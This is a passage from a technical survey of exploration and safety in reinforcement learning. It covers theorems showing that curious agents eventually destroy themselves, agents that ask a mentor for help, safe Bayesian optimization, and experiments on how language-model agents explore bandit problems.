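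A single permanent mistake adds to an agent's regret forever. Asymptotic optimality, the standard that Leike found most defensible, compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its present position. Strong asymptotic optimality means that, in every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, the difference

best value from here − value of the agent's policy from here

goes to zero with probability 1. Values are expected discounted future rewards, scaled so that a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1. An agent behind the wrong door meets this standard, because nothing it could do there would earn more. The weak form requires only that the average of this difference over all steps so far goes to zero.

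Cohen and colleagues proved that even an agent that meets only this standard is in danger. Their theorem uses two definitions:

- The **no heaven** assumption says that the agent's value in the real environment never approaches 1, so it can't get near-maximal rewards forever. Single rewards may still reach the maximum infinitely often.
- An event is **accessible infinitely often** if some recognizable situation keeps recurring, and a fixed policy followed for a fixed number of steps from there would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε above zero.

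Under the no heaven assumption, for any given event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or lose access to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or eventually has no recurring opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so an advanced agent without any such means would have lost much of its ability to act.

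### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof depends on the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose a robot passes an open shaft every morning. Each jump into the shaft has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, and otherwise it climbs out unharmed. The robot's value without jumping is 0.6.

1. Suppose there is some chance that the robot jumps exactly three times and never again, although it passes the shaft every morning forever.
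2. Consider a second world that matches the real one until the fourth jump and then gives a reward of 1 forever. A program can compute this world, so the robot must become optimal there too.
3. As long as the robot doesn't make the fourth jump, it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves in the same way.
4. In the second world, jumping would have a value of 1 every morning. The robot's own policy has a value of 0.6, so it falls short by 0.4 every morning forever.
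5. The robot is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second world, which contradicts the guarantee. It has to jump a fourth time, and by the same argument a fifth and a thousandth.

The no heaven assumption matters in the fourth step, because without it the robot's value might approach 1 and the shortfall could vanish.

The lemma also covers acts that take several steps, such as unlocking a gate and then jumping. By the argument above, the robot unlocks the gate infinitely often. Each time, it is one step from completing the sequence, and it must jump in case the world rewards one more completion. The same reasoning applies to sequences of any length.

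The theorem follows because the chance of surviving N jumps is at most 0.99ᴺ, which is 37% after 100 jumps and 0.004% after 1,000. With infinitely many jumps, the chance of survival is zero.

The second world is the reverse of the punishing world in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, with an untested possibility of reward instead of punishment.

For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, the theorem covers only situations that recur with a positive long-run frequency. It covers a shaft that the robot passes once a year but not one that it passes on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

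### Limits of the theorem

The theorem does not give a date for the robot's destruction. Suppose the robot jumps on day t with probability 1/t. It would jump infinitely often, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. But its chance of destruction is only 8.4% in the first ten years and 10.5% in the first hundred, and it would take about 10³⁰ days to reach 50%. About a third of the ten-year risk falls in the first ten days.

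The theorem also concerns idealized agents. Its proof needs a guarantee that covers every computable world, including one contrived to reward the thousandth jump. If the designers rule out such worlds, or accept that the agent will do badly in them, the contradiction disappears. The theorem doesn't apply to the Bayesian agent that stops exploring, which isn't asymptotically optimal, or to practical deep learning agents, none of which has such a guarantee.

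Finally, the dangerous event has to stay within reach. If someone fences off the shaft after a month, the robot loses access to it and suffers no harm. "Incapacitated" is too strong a word for losing access to a shaft. To be protected this way, however, an agent in the real world would need fences around every recurring way of destroying itself.

A simpler argument applies to agents with finite lives. Suppose the designers want a guarantee that the robot will find any single action that leads to permanent high reward, with a probability of 95% within 1,000 steps. If that action instead destroys the robot, the world looks identical until the robot takes it, so the robot has the same 95% probability of destroying itself within 1,000 steps. This argument doesn't require a limit or an infinite list of worlds, but it holds only if the hazard and the opportunity look the same beforehand. A robot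 that can see how deep the shaft is, and knows what falling does to machines, can treat the two cases differently.

### Exploration that fades but never ends

Simple exploration rules don't achieve asymptotic optimality in general environments. For example, an agent that acts at random with probability 1/t at step t may miss an effect that is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because on average it acts at random at only one of those steps, even if it runs forever. Of the three best-known agents that do achieve asymptotic optimality, one is based on Thompson sampling, and the other two, BayesExp and Inq, explore according to how much they expect to learn.

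BayesExp explores in bursts whenever its expected information gain is above a threshold that falls toward zero over time. During a burst, it ignores reward and follows the policy that it expects to change its beliefs the most, like the knowledge-seeking agent that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter defined for stochastic environments in 2013. Inq decides at random whether to explore, and is more likely to do so when it expects to gain more information.

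Both agents start with a prior of finite entropy, so they have only a finite amount to learn. They explore less and less often, which might seem to protect them. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 1/2 that jumping never helps, and 1/(2n(n + 1)) that the nth jump brings permanent reward. After n failed jumps, the probability that the next one will succeed is 1/(n + 2)². The expected information gain from another jump is about 0.06 bits after ten jumps and 0.0014 bits after a hundred.

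The gain shrinks with every jump but never reaches zero, and it doesn't change while the robot stays away from the shaft. BayesExp's threshold keeps falling and eventually drops below 0.0014, so the robot jumps again once nothing else offers more information. Inq keeps a small, constant chance of exploring until it jumps. Both agents therefore keep jumping, at longer and longer intervals. Cohen and colleagues point out that these agents and the Thompson sampling agent try everything even if the no heaven assumption is false.

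All three agents were tested in a simulated world of 10 × 10 cells, with results averaged over 20 runs. Reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The agents initially believed that each cell was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. All three explored until they fell into traps. An agent that left exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were did better.

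Under the agents' prior, learning that an unknown cell contains a trap gives 2 bits of information, the same as learning that it contains a dispenser.

Rewarding information gain protects an agent from noise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes an alarm environment in which a bonus for rarely seen observations can make an agent keep a random display running instead of making an inspection. A knowledge-seeking agent would avoid that trap, but it would not avoid the shaft.

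A knowledge-seeking agent that plans far enough ahead has its own reason to avoid destruction, because it would learn nothing afterwards. This protects it only from hazards its model already predicts. It also gives the agent no reason to avoid harming people or their property, as long as it can go on learning.

### Why hazards look novel

In the section "Dancing with skulls" of their study of random network distillation (RND), Burda and colleagues report that agents often kept interacting with dangerous objects after collecting all the game reward they could reliably get. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. It behaved similarly in Pitfall!. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states may be rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. The agent's novelty reward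 rose sharply when it lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

An exploration bonus can keep attracting an agent to a dangerous state even after the agent has learned to avoid it. Suppose the bonus for a state is 1/√n, where n is the number of earlier visits. A corridor visited 10,000 times has a bonus of 0.01, while a ledge visited four times has a bonus of 0.5. If the agent learns to stay away from the ledge, the ledge's bonus stays at 0.5.

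Designers usually add a weighted intrinsic reward to the task reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this changes the agent's reward function. If touching the skull reduces the task reward by 0.2 but adds 0.3 in weighted novelty, touching it is the right choice under the new function.

Burda and colleagues also found that curious agents explored more rooms when the calculation of future novelty continued past "game over". In one run with this setting, an agent given no game reward explored 21 rooms. They argued that continuing the calculation is natural in a simulated game, where the real penalty for dying is having to replay familiar parts. A physical robot that calculated its returns in the same way would treat a fatal fall as a short delay.

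### What experiments have measured

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) measured safety costs while agents explored. On a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole, agents spent ten episodes looking for states where their learned model was most uncertain. OPAX, an existing exploration method that ignores safety, broke the cost limits, as did a version of ActSafe that planned only with its average model. The full ActSafe also required every plan to stay within the cost limit under the worst plausible model, and it incurred no costs. ActSafe and OPAX both covered the pendulum's states well, but ActSafe reached a lower reward on the task that followed.

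This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curiosity, because all three agents were curious. In a further test, As and colleagues gave agents camera images and very sparse rewards. ActSafe earned far more than an agent that pursued only the task reward, and it broke its constraint only once across the three tasks. However, these agents began with 200,000 warm-up steps in which safety costs didn't count.

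In some experiments, agents perform worse when an intrinsic reward is removed. *Intrinsic-Motivation Multi-Robot Social Formation Navigation with Coordinated Exploration* (2025) trained robots to follow a leader among pedestrians. Without the novelty term, the robots succeeded in 93.7% of trials and collided in 6.3%, and the paper reports better overall performance with the full intrinsic reward.

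*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) trained two language-model agents that differed only in an intrinsic penalty that broadened exploration. The table gives the average number of actions per episode that an agent tried but the environment didn't allow, not counting the first.

| Test set | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9.87 | 4.65 |
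| Second | 10.12 | 5.09 |

The agent with the penalty also succeeded considerably more often. But the moves were invalid rather than dangerous, and both studies measured the agents' performance, not the harm they did while learning. An agent that encounters more situations may well be safer after training, even if it has more accidents while training.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used an automated search over four generic drives to find an intrinsic reward that helped agents both on their training tasks and on a new one. When the researchers added an action that reset the environment, which had not been available during the search, learning collapsed and the agents did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone. A reward that is safe in the environments used to choose it may therefore fail in an environment with one extra action.

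Novelty could instead serve as a warning. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested this in a simulated driving task with a cost budget of 25, replacing a danger score from an image-reading model with RND novelty. Every run ended over budget. The novelty signal was so small that it shifted the budget by less than 0.005 and had almost no influence on training. According to the paper, the comparison wasn't matched and nobody checked whether novel moments were the costly ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether novelty predicts danger.

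Agents that learn a range of skills without being given a task face the same problem. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, explain that these methods reward skills for changing the environment, whether or not the changes are safe. In a simulated room with hazardous areas, they added a reward learned from simulated human preferences, and the agent avoided the hazards while still covering the safe areas well. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), a real robot discovered its own skills, but its designers had to define a set of safe states by hand.

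### Using uncertainty in both directions

An agent can use an estimate of its uncertainty to decide what to explore or what to avoid. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes a safety filter that steers an agent away from predicted failures and from regions where its model is uncertain. But an agent that always avoided uncertain regions would learn nothing about them. The paper also describes a method without an explicit filter, which avoids failures by planning ahead at each decision. A simplified version of this method substantially reduced failures during training.

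*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) sends a humanoid robot toward states of high uncertainty but away from an "avoid set". This set contains only states with high predicted failure and low uncertainty, so the robot avoids falls it can predict with confidence. It still seeks out states when it can't tell whether it would recover from them.

A separate safety policy also has to learn from data. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trained one before exploration began and used it to prevent mistakes. The remaining failures came mainly from regions where the safety policy had too little training. An agent seeking information would often expect to learn the most in those same regions.

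## How can an agent learn when some mistakes cannot be undone?

An agent facing two identical one-way doors can only guess. To do better, it needs information that doesn't come from trying the doors. It could ask a mentor, do nothing in unfamiliar situations, or start from actions its designers know to be safe and move outward in small steps.

When mistakes are permanent, small risks add up. Suppose each step carries a 0.1% chance of an accident that ends the run. Over 1,000 steps, the agent has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of an accident. To keep that chance below 1%, the risk per step must be below about 0.001%, a hundred times smaller.

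A risk per step that shrinks as the run gets longer may still be too large for the agent to survive. If the risk per step is 1/√T in a run of T steps, the average loss per step goes to zero as T grows, which is the usual standard for a learning agent. But in a run of 100 steps the risk is 10% per step, and the agent has a 0.003% chance of surviving. In a run of 10,000 steps the risk falls to 1% per step, but survival is practically impossible.

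### A mentor who explores for the agent

In response to their own theorem about curious agents, Cohen and colleagues proposed an idealized agent called Mentee. Like the pessimistic agent with a mentor, Mentee has a prior over possible worlds and another over the mentor's possible policies. When Mentee explores, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, Mentee follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its beliefs, whereas the pessimistic agent follows the one with the best worst case.

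Mentee defers to the mentor with probability

β = Σₘ Σₖ min(1, η·G(m, k)/m) / (m²(m + 1))

Here m is the length of a stretch of steps and k runs from 0 to m − 1. G(m, k) is how much Mentee expected, k steps ago, to learn about the world and the mentor if the mentor acted for m steps. The designers choose the constant η. The formula multiplies the expected information per step by η, caps the result at 1, and averages it over all stretches. One-step stretches have a total weight of 1/2, two-step stretches 1/6 and three-step stretches 1/12.

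With η = 0.1 and an expected gain of 2 bits per step for every stretch, Mentee defers with probability 0.2. If the gain falls to 0.01 bits per step, Mentee defers about once in 1,000 steps. The terms with k above 0 keep the probability from dropping after a promising stretch has begun, so the mentor has a chance to finish something that takes several steps.

Like BayesExp and Inq, Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. By then Mentee predicts the results of the mentor's policy accurately, so it would notice if its own policy earned less. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, as the pessimistic agent does. The proof again assumes that the real world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models, and it also requires the agent's planning horizon to stay bounded.

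Inq uses almost the same formula, but it chooses its own exploratory actions. Mentee gets its information from whatever the mentor chooses to do.

Mentee did better than the three asymptotically optimal agents in the grid of traps, as expected, since only Mentee had a mentor that knew about the traps. Mentee also earned more than its mentor while deferring to it on only about 6.7% of steps, so an agent can improve on the behaviour it learns from. This mentor was easy to beat, though, because it moved at random apart from avoiding the traps.

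Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor's behavior, but Cohen and colleagues don't claim that the agent is safe overall. It could generalize badly and destroy itself while acting on its own.

Mentee can also stop learning too early. If the mentor always walks the same corridor, it soon expects to learn nothing more from watching, and it stops deferring while the rest of the building is still unknown. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because an agent that stays in the corridor can still match the mentor.

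### When small risks multiply

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model an agent whose risks compound. At each step the agent observes an input, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. Regret is the mentor's probability for the whole run minus the agent's. The agent never observes a payoff, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

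The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar input adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two inputs, for some constant L.

With L = 0.01, an answer from a distance of 0.1 adds at most a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. An agent that made such a mistake on each of 1,000 steps could have a 63% chance of catastrophe. To bring this down to 1%, the agent could use only answers from within a distance of 0.001, which limits the risk from each mistake to 0.001%. Or it could learn the mentor's policy well enough to make only ten such mistakes.

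In general, an agent cannot guarantee that it will avoid catastrophe without asking for help often. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor for help shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, its worst-case regret goes to 1. In the worst case, then, an agent on a long run is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

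In the construction, with numbers added for illustration, an agent has two actions and may ask 1,000 questions in a million steps. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and L is 1. The construction divides that range into 10,000 sections and flips a coin in each to decide which action is safe there. The other action adds no risk at the edges of the section and 0.005% risk in the middle.

An answer in one section gives no information about any other, so the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It is wrong on about 450,000 steps, each of which adds an average risk of 0.0025%. Its probability of surviving is e^(−11.25), or about one in 77,000.

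With a million sections, the agent would have to guess in almost all of them, but each mistake would be so mild that the agent would still survive with probability at least 0.6. The proof uses a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of steps.

### When the mentor's policy can be learned

In the example with 10,000 sections, the mentor's policy could be any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns, so however many sections the agent asks about, it cannot infer the mentor's answers for the rest. The result changes if the agent knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a particular class that an ordinary learner could learn.

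Suppose the mentor follows one of 1,024 known protocols, each of which answers yes or no. If the learner always gives the answer that most of the remaining protocols give, each mistake rules out at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes. The same idea extends to some infinite classes. For a class with Littlestone dimension d, some learner makes at most d mistakes, whatever order the inputs arrive in. Plaut and colleagues also cover classes with finite VC dimension, a weaker condition, as long as the inputs aren't too concentrated in one place.

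This learner gets the right answer after every step. If it gets only a tenth of the answers, chosen at random, it may make ten times as many mistakes, or 100 in the example. If each mistake carries a 0.1% risk, the total risk is nearly 10%, so the agent must also reduce the risk from each mistake.

The algorithm's learner proposes an action and, at random steps, asks the mentor what to do to improve its model of the mentor's policy. Before the agent takes a proposed action, it finds the earlier input nearest to the current one for which the mentor chose that action. If the distance between the two inputs exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the mentor instead. The learner limits the number of mistakes, and the threshold limits the harm from each one. For a suitable threshold, the regret for the whole run and the share of steps on which the agent asks both go to zero as the run gets longer.

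The agent needs local generalization because a single wrong answer could be fatal without it. Plaut and colleagues show that, without local generalization, no guarantee is possible even for some classes that are easy to learn.

### Mistakes that change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent's actions don't affect its next situation, and its only goal is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that earn reward in a world where some states can't be reached from others and nobody resets the agent. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and then acts independently. If the mentor takes the good door and the agent takes the bad one, the agent's regret grows on every later step. Under asymptotic optimality, by contrast, the mistake would stop counting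 against the agent as soon as the door closed.

The proof shows that if the agent's total regret in the avoidance problem is at most R and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most (T + 1)·R in reward over T steps. With R = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, it loses at most about 10. The agent can lose all of its later reward after one mistake, so the total chance of a mistake has to be small.

The agent again asks when its state is farther than T^(−1/(n+1)) from those it has asked about, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. With one dimension and a million steps, the threshold is 0.001. Earlier guarantees for such worlds assumed a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about every one. This guarantee also holds when there are infinitely many states.

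However, the number of questions grows quickly with the number of dimensions, because the agent has to ask about every region it visits. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of steps with a question is T^(−1/(2n+2)) for T steps and n dimensions. Over a million steps, the bound is 3% for one dimension, 10% for two and 53% for ten. With ten dimensions, it falls to 10% only after 10²² steps. The bound on lost reward has the same exponent, so it weakens in the same way. Plaut and colleagues suggest that earlier data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

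The method also needs a perfect measure of how far one state is from another. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the two would still count as similar under a measure based on size alone, and the agent could copy the wrong answer from one to the other. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem.

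If every state is unfamiliar, the agent asks at every step. Each answer gives the agent new data, so this isn't turn-off, but the mentor makes every decision. If the mentor leaves, the method specifies no safe action for an unfamiliar state. The agent also never tries to do better than the mentor, since it learns only from the mentor's answers, not from its own rewards.

### Doing nothing when nobody can help

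*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) removes the mentor. On each round the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but there is no limit on how much the agent can lose. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and it is positive at one familiar point, the origin. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is.

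Abstaining gives the agent no information about what committing would have earned. Likewise, a cautious controller with an input of zero gets no information about what a nonzero input would have done.

Liaw and Plaut proved that caution is necessary. Many bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once. If the inputs are so spread out that their average distance from the origin is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Waiting a fixed number of rounds first doesn't prevent this.

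They also proved that in some problems no rule, however cautious, can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Suppose that all the inputs in a run of 1,000 rounds lie at a distance of 1,000, and L is 1. Committing might give 1 every time, or it might give −999. An agent that commits even once could lose 999, but one that never commits could miss out on 1,000.

Learning succeeds when enough inputs are close to familiar ones. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm sets a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin and abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until it can conclude with high confidence that committing there is harmful. For one dimension and 1,000 rounds, the radius is 6.9 and there are about 140 cells, each 0.1 wide. With L = 1, the expected loss from a single commitment inside the region is at most about 7, which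 is small over 1,000 rounds.

The agent is cautious about where it experiments, but within that region it is optimistic about every cell. The pessimistic agent that scored untried actions by a lower bound would never have started experimenting.

The guarantee holds if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, whatever that distribution is. As the run gets longer, the region grows to contain almost all inputs, so the regret per round goes to zero, although this can take a very long time. If the probability of an input beyond distance r is 1/r, the agent abstains on 14% of inputs in a run of 1,000 rounds, 7% in a run of a million and 3.6% in a run of a trillion.

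Outside the region, the agent behaves for the whole run like a controller that has turned off. The region's radius depends only on the planned number of rounds, so hundreds of good results at the edge would not change it. Liaw and Plaut suggest that future versions could extend the region around cells that have proved safe.

The algorithm also needs L and the noise level as inputs. It models a catastrophe as a very large loss, not as a state the agent can't leave. A loss of 1,000 would therefore ruin a run of 1,000 rounds but not a run of a million.

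### Widening a safe region

Some methods for tuning machines already use evidence to update the boundary between safe and unsafe settings. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for a system's best setting while keeping every trial above a safety threshold. They applied it to movie recommendation and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation.

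SafeOpt starts with settings known to be safe and assumes that nearby settings give similar results. Suppose a safety score must not fall below 0 and changes by at most 1 per unit of the setting. If tests show the score at setting 3 is at least 0.4, every setting from 2.6 to 3.4 is safe. If the score at 3.4 then turns out to be at least 0.5, the safe region extends to 3.9.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes a modified version of SafeOpt that tunes the controller of a small helicopter with four rotors. The algorithm tries only settings that are very likely to be safe. Among these, it picks either one that could still be the best or one whose result could enlarge the safe region. The most uncertain settings usually lie on the region's boundary, so exploration tends to happen there.

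*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extends SafeOpt to several safety requirements that are separate from performance. For example, a controller that reacts strongly can follow its target well on average but overshoot and break a limit. The method must keep the system safe with high probability over the entire sequence of experiments, not just in each trial.

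The safe region can stop growing before it includes the best setting. Suppose the score is negative between settings 5 and 6, and the best setting is 8. The score just below 5 can't be larger than the distance to 5, so no result there can show that a setting beyond 5 is safe, and SafeOpt never reaches 8. Berkenkamp and colleagues aim only for the best setting that the algorithm can reach safely from its starting point. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids the problem by assuming a better starting set of safe settings. For linear constraints, the size of this set only has to grow in proportion to the number of dimensions.

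The safe region can also stop growing where every setting is safe. Suppose the score falls by 0.5 per unit to a low of 0.04 at setting 5, then rises again. With measurements accurate to within 0.05, the region stops growing at 4.98. Taking about 2.8 times as many measurements at each point reduces the error to 0.03, and the region can then grow past 5. SafeOpt can keep collecting useful data at the edge of the region if its rule for choosing trials keeps selecting points there, unlike a cautious controller whose input has shrunk to almost nothing.

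*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) considers a rule that chooses trials inside the safe region for what they reveal about the best value. The rule widens the region only while the best setting could plausibly be near its boundary. After that, it keeps testing the interior for a large number of trials, even if the region could still grow and the best setting actually lies outside it.

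A rule that only looks for the best setting inside the known safe region stops producing the data that would show where else it is safe to go, much as in turn-off. A rule that only explores has the opposite fault: it keeps sampling near the border until the region can't grow, then measures the border very precisely before it turns to the interior. The paper's algorithm alternates between widening the region and looking for the best setting inside it.

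### Requiring a way back

A robot may be unable to leave a place it has moved to, even if the place itself is safe. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) therefore defines safety by whether the agent can return. Its algorithm considers only policies that are guaranteed to be safe in this sense and chooses one that favours exploration. According to the paper, this method explored better than classical methods in experiments that included simulated Martian terrain, but safe exploration may be suboptimal.

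*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines this requirement with SafeOpt's assumption that similar places are similarly safe. A state has to pass three tests before the agent may enter it:

- The results from nearby states show that it is safe.
- The agent can reach it without passing through an unsafe state.
- The agent can get back to the states it already trusts through safe states, in one step or several.

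For example, a rover might be stable on a ledge a metre below it but unable to climb back up. It is allowed to go down only if it has established that another safe route, such as a ramp, leads back up. If the rover can see the ramp only from the ledge, it will never go down and never learn that it could have returned.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) uses the same tests but keeps two versions of the safe set, one pessimistic and one optimistic. Comparing the two lets designers tell whether exploration has finished or only stalled. If the optimistic set is larger, some states outside the pessimistic set might still turn out to be safe, and more measurements could be worthwhile.

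No measurement helps when a useful action really is irreversible. In the problem with two one-way doors, suppose the reward per step is 1 in one room, 0 in the other and 0 outside. Guessing a door gives an average reward of 0.5 per step, but an agent that requires a way back stays outside forever and gets nothing. If the reward in the bad room is −30 instead, guessing gives an average of −14.5 per step, and staying outside is the right choice. The agent stays outside in both cases because its requirement does not depend on how much it could gain or lose.

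## Do language-model agents explore too little or too much?

Unlike a bandit algorithm, a language-model agent usually has no exploration rule written by its designers. It is built around a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. A program describes the task to the model, carries out each action the model writes, adds the result to the text and prompts the model for the next action. The model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so the agent can learn about its surroundings only from the growing text. This loop doesn't keep a posterior or add an exploration bonus, so how much the agent explores depends on what the model learned in training and on the wording of its instructions.

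### Bandits in a prompt

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave language models a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the other four did so with probability 0.4. Before each choice, the model received a description of the game and the results so far. The main experiments lasted 100 rounds and used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

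Many runs ended in what the researchers call a suffix failure, in which the agent never chooses the best action again after some point. As in greedy lock-in, a longer run doesn't help. They measured this as the share of runs in which the agent never chose the best button in the second half. The table gives this share for GPT-4 and three standard algorithms, along with how often each agent used its least-used button, where 100% means that it used all five equally.

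| Agent | Runs without the best button in the second half | Use of the least-used button |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 28% |
| UCB, an optimistic algorithm | 2% | 18% |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 5% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 3% |
| GPT-4, with a hint to explore | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with results summarized as averages | 60% | 7% |
| GPT-4, giving probabilities instead of one button | 0% | 41% |
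| GPT-4, with hint, summary and a reminder to reason | 0% | 33% |

Each GPT-4 figure comes from ten runs, too few to distinguish 50% from 70% but enough to distinguish either from 2%. Average reward would have hidden the problem. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than Thompson sampling over 100 rounds, because the runs that happened to settle on the best button did very well. Over 500 rounds, more than 60% of its 20 runs were suffix failures, and its reward fell well below that of the two algorithms that explore.

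GPT-4 explored too much when the prompt asked it to give a probability for each button. It kept using all five buttons at similar rates even as results came in, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a uniform-like failure. Over 200 rounds, it earned much less reward than the standard algorithms. The same model could explore too little or too much on the same problem, depending on the form of answer the prompt requested.

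The only configuration that worked on this problem combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's average reward and a reminder to reason step by step. In 40 runs of 200 rounds each, 3% were suffix failures, compared with 12% when the model read the raw list of results. The summary is easy to write for five buttons but much harder when the agent tries each action only once or twice, as it often does in a large problem.

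A single choice can't show whether an agent is too greedy. Researchers gave GPT-3.5 and the standard algorithms prepared histories of 30 rounds and asked for the next choice. UCB took the least-tried button in 46% of cases when the earlier choices were random, but in only 9% when it had made them itself. GPT-3.5's choices often fell within the range of the standard algorithms' choices, even with prompts under which it failed over whole runs.

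### Action names that outweigh results

According to *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4 often settled early on the worse of two actions unless the prompt told it to explore. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models had a fixed number of tries in each of several interactive tasks. Simple strategies that explored first, then exploited, beat the models on every task and for every number of tries tested. In one task, the model had to find the highest point of an unknown landscape. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, often found a local peak early and spent most of its remaining tries near it.

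Some newer models handle a small bandit problem well, as long as the names of the actions carry no meaning. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, used three actions that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so one try of each was enough to find the best. Regret ranged from 0 for always taking the best action to 1 for always taking the worst. UCB1 scored 0.15. With random strings such as "f4tjo5" as names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also scored 0.15 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 or 0.16.

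They then gave the actions meaningful names. In the "rank" rows below, the names were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the "knowledge" rows, the task was to recommend clothing, and the model could guess from general knowledge which item was best. Helpful names matched the rewards, while misleading ones swapped the names of the best and worst actions.

| Model | Names | Regret, random strings | Regret, helpful names | Regret, misleading names |
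|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Rank | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Rank | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Rank | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | Knowledge | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Knowledge | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Knowledge | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

An agent can reach zero regret when actions have helpful names, which an algorithm that ignores names can't do because it has to try the bad actions to rule them out. Skipping exploration is right if the names are reliable, but an agent that skips it can't notice when they aren't. A model that takes the action called "Highest" and receives 25 has seen nothing that contradicts the name, since 25 could well be the highest reward available. If the name is wrong, the model's belief is a decoy, like those that trap a greedy agent.

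The sign of the reward also mattered. Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from each reward in the same problem, making them −25, −50 and −75. This changes neither the best action nor the regret from missing it, but the models explored much more. In a further test, the researchers chose the model's first action, returned a number between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model switched. Qwen3 and OLMo were far more likely to switch when the number was below zero. Austin and colleagues attribute this to the rewards models have learned to expect from their training text. A greedy agent that expected a reward of about 0 from every untried action would do the same, so switching after a negative reward isn't evidence that the model is looking for information.

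Adding a warning about misleading names and an instruction to explore made the models try more actions. This usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful. The main results come from ten runs per condition, so the large gaps between results with helpful and misleading names are more reliable than the differences between models.

*When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that training language models on bandit problems, by either imitation or reinforcement learning, improved their results largely because they became better at exploiting what they had already found. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) trains models by rewarding a set of answers to the same problem for correctness and for differences in reasoning strategy. On reasoning benchmarks, the trained models were more likely to get at least one answer right in several attempts. This is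 exploration across separate attempts, so it doesn't show that an agent would gather more information within one.

### Agents that ignore a ready-made solution

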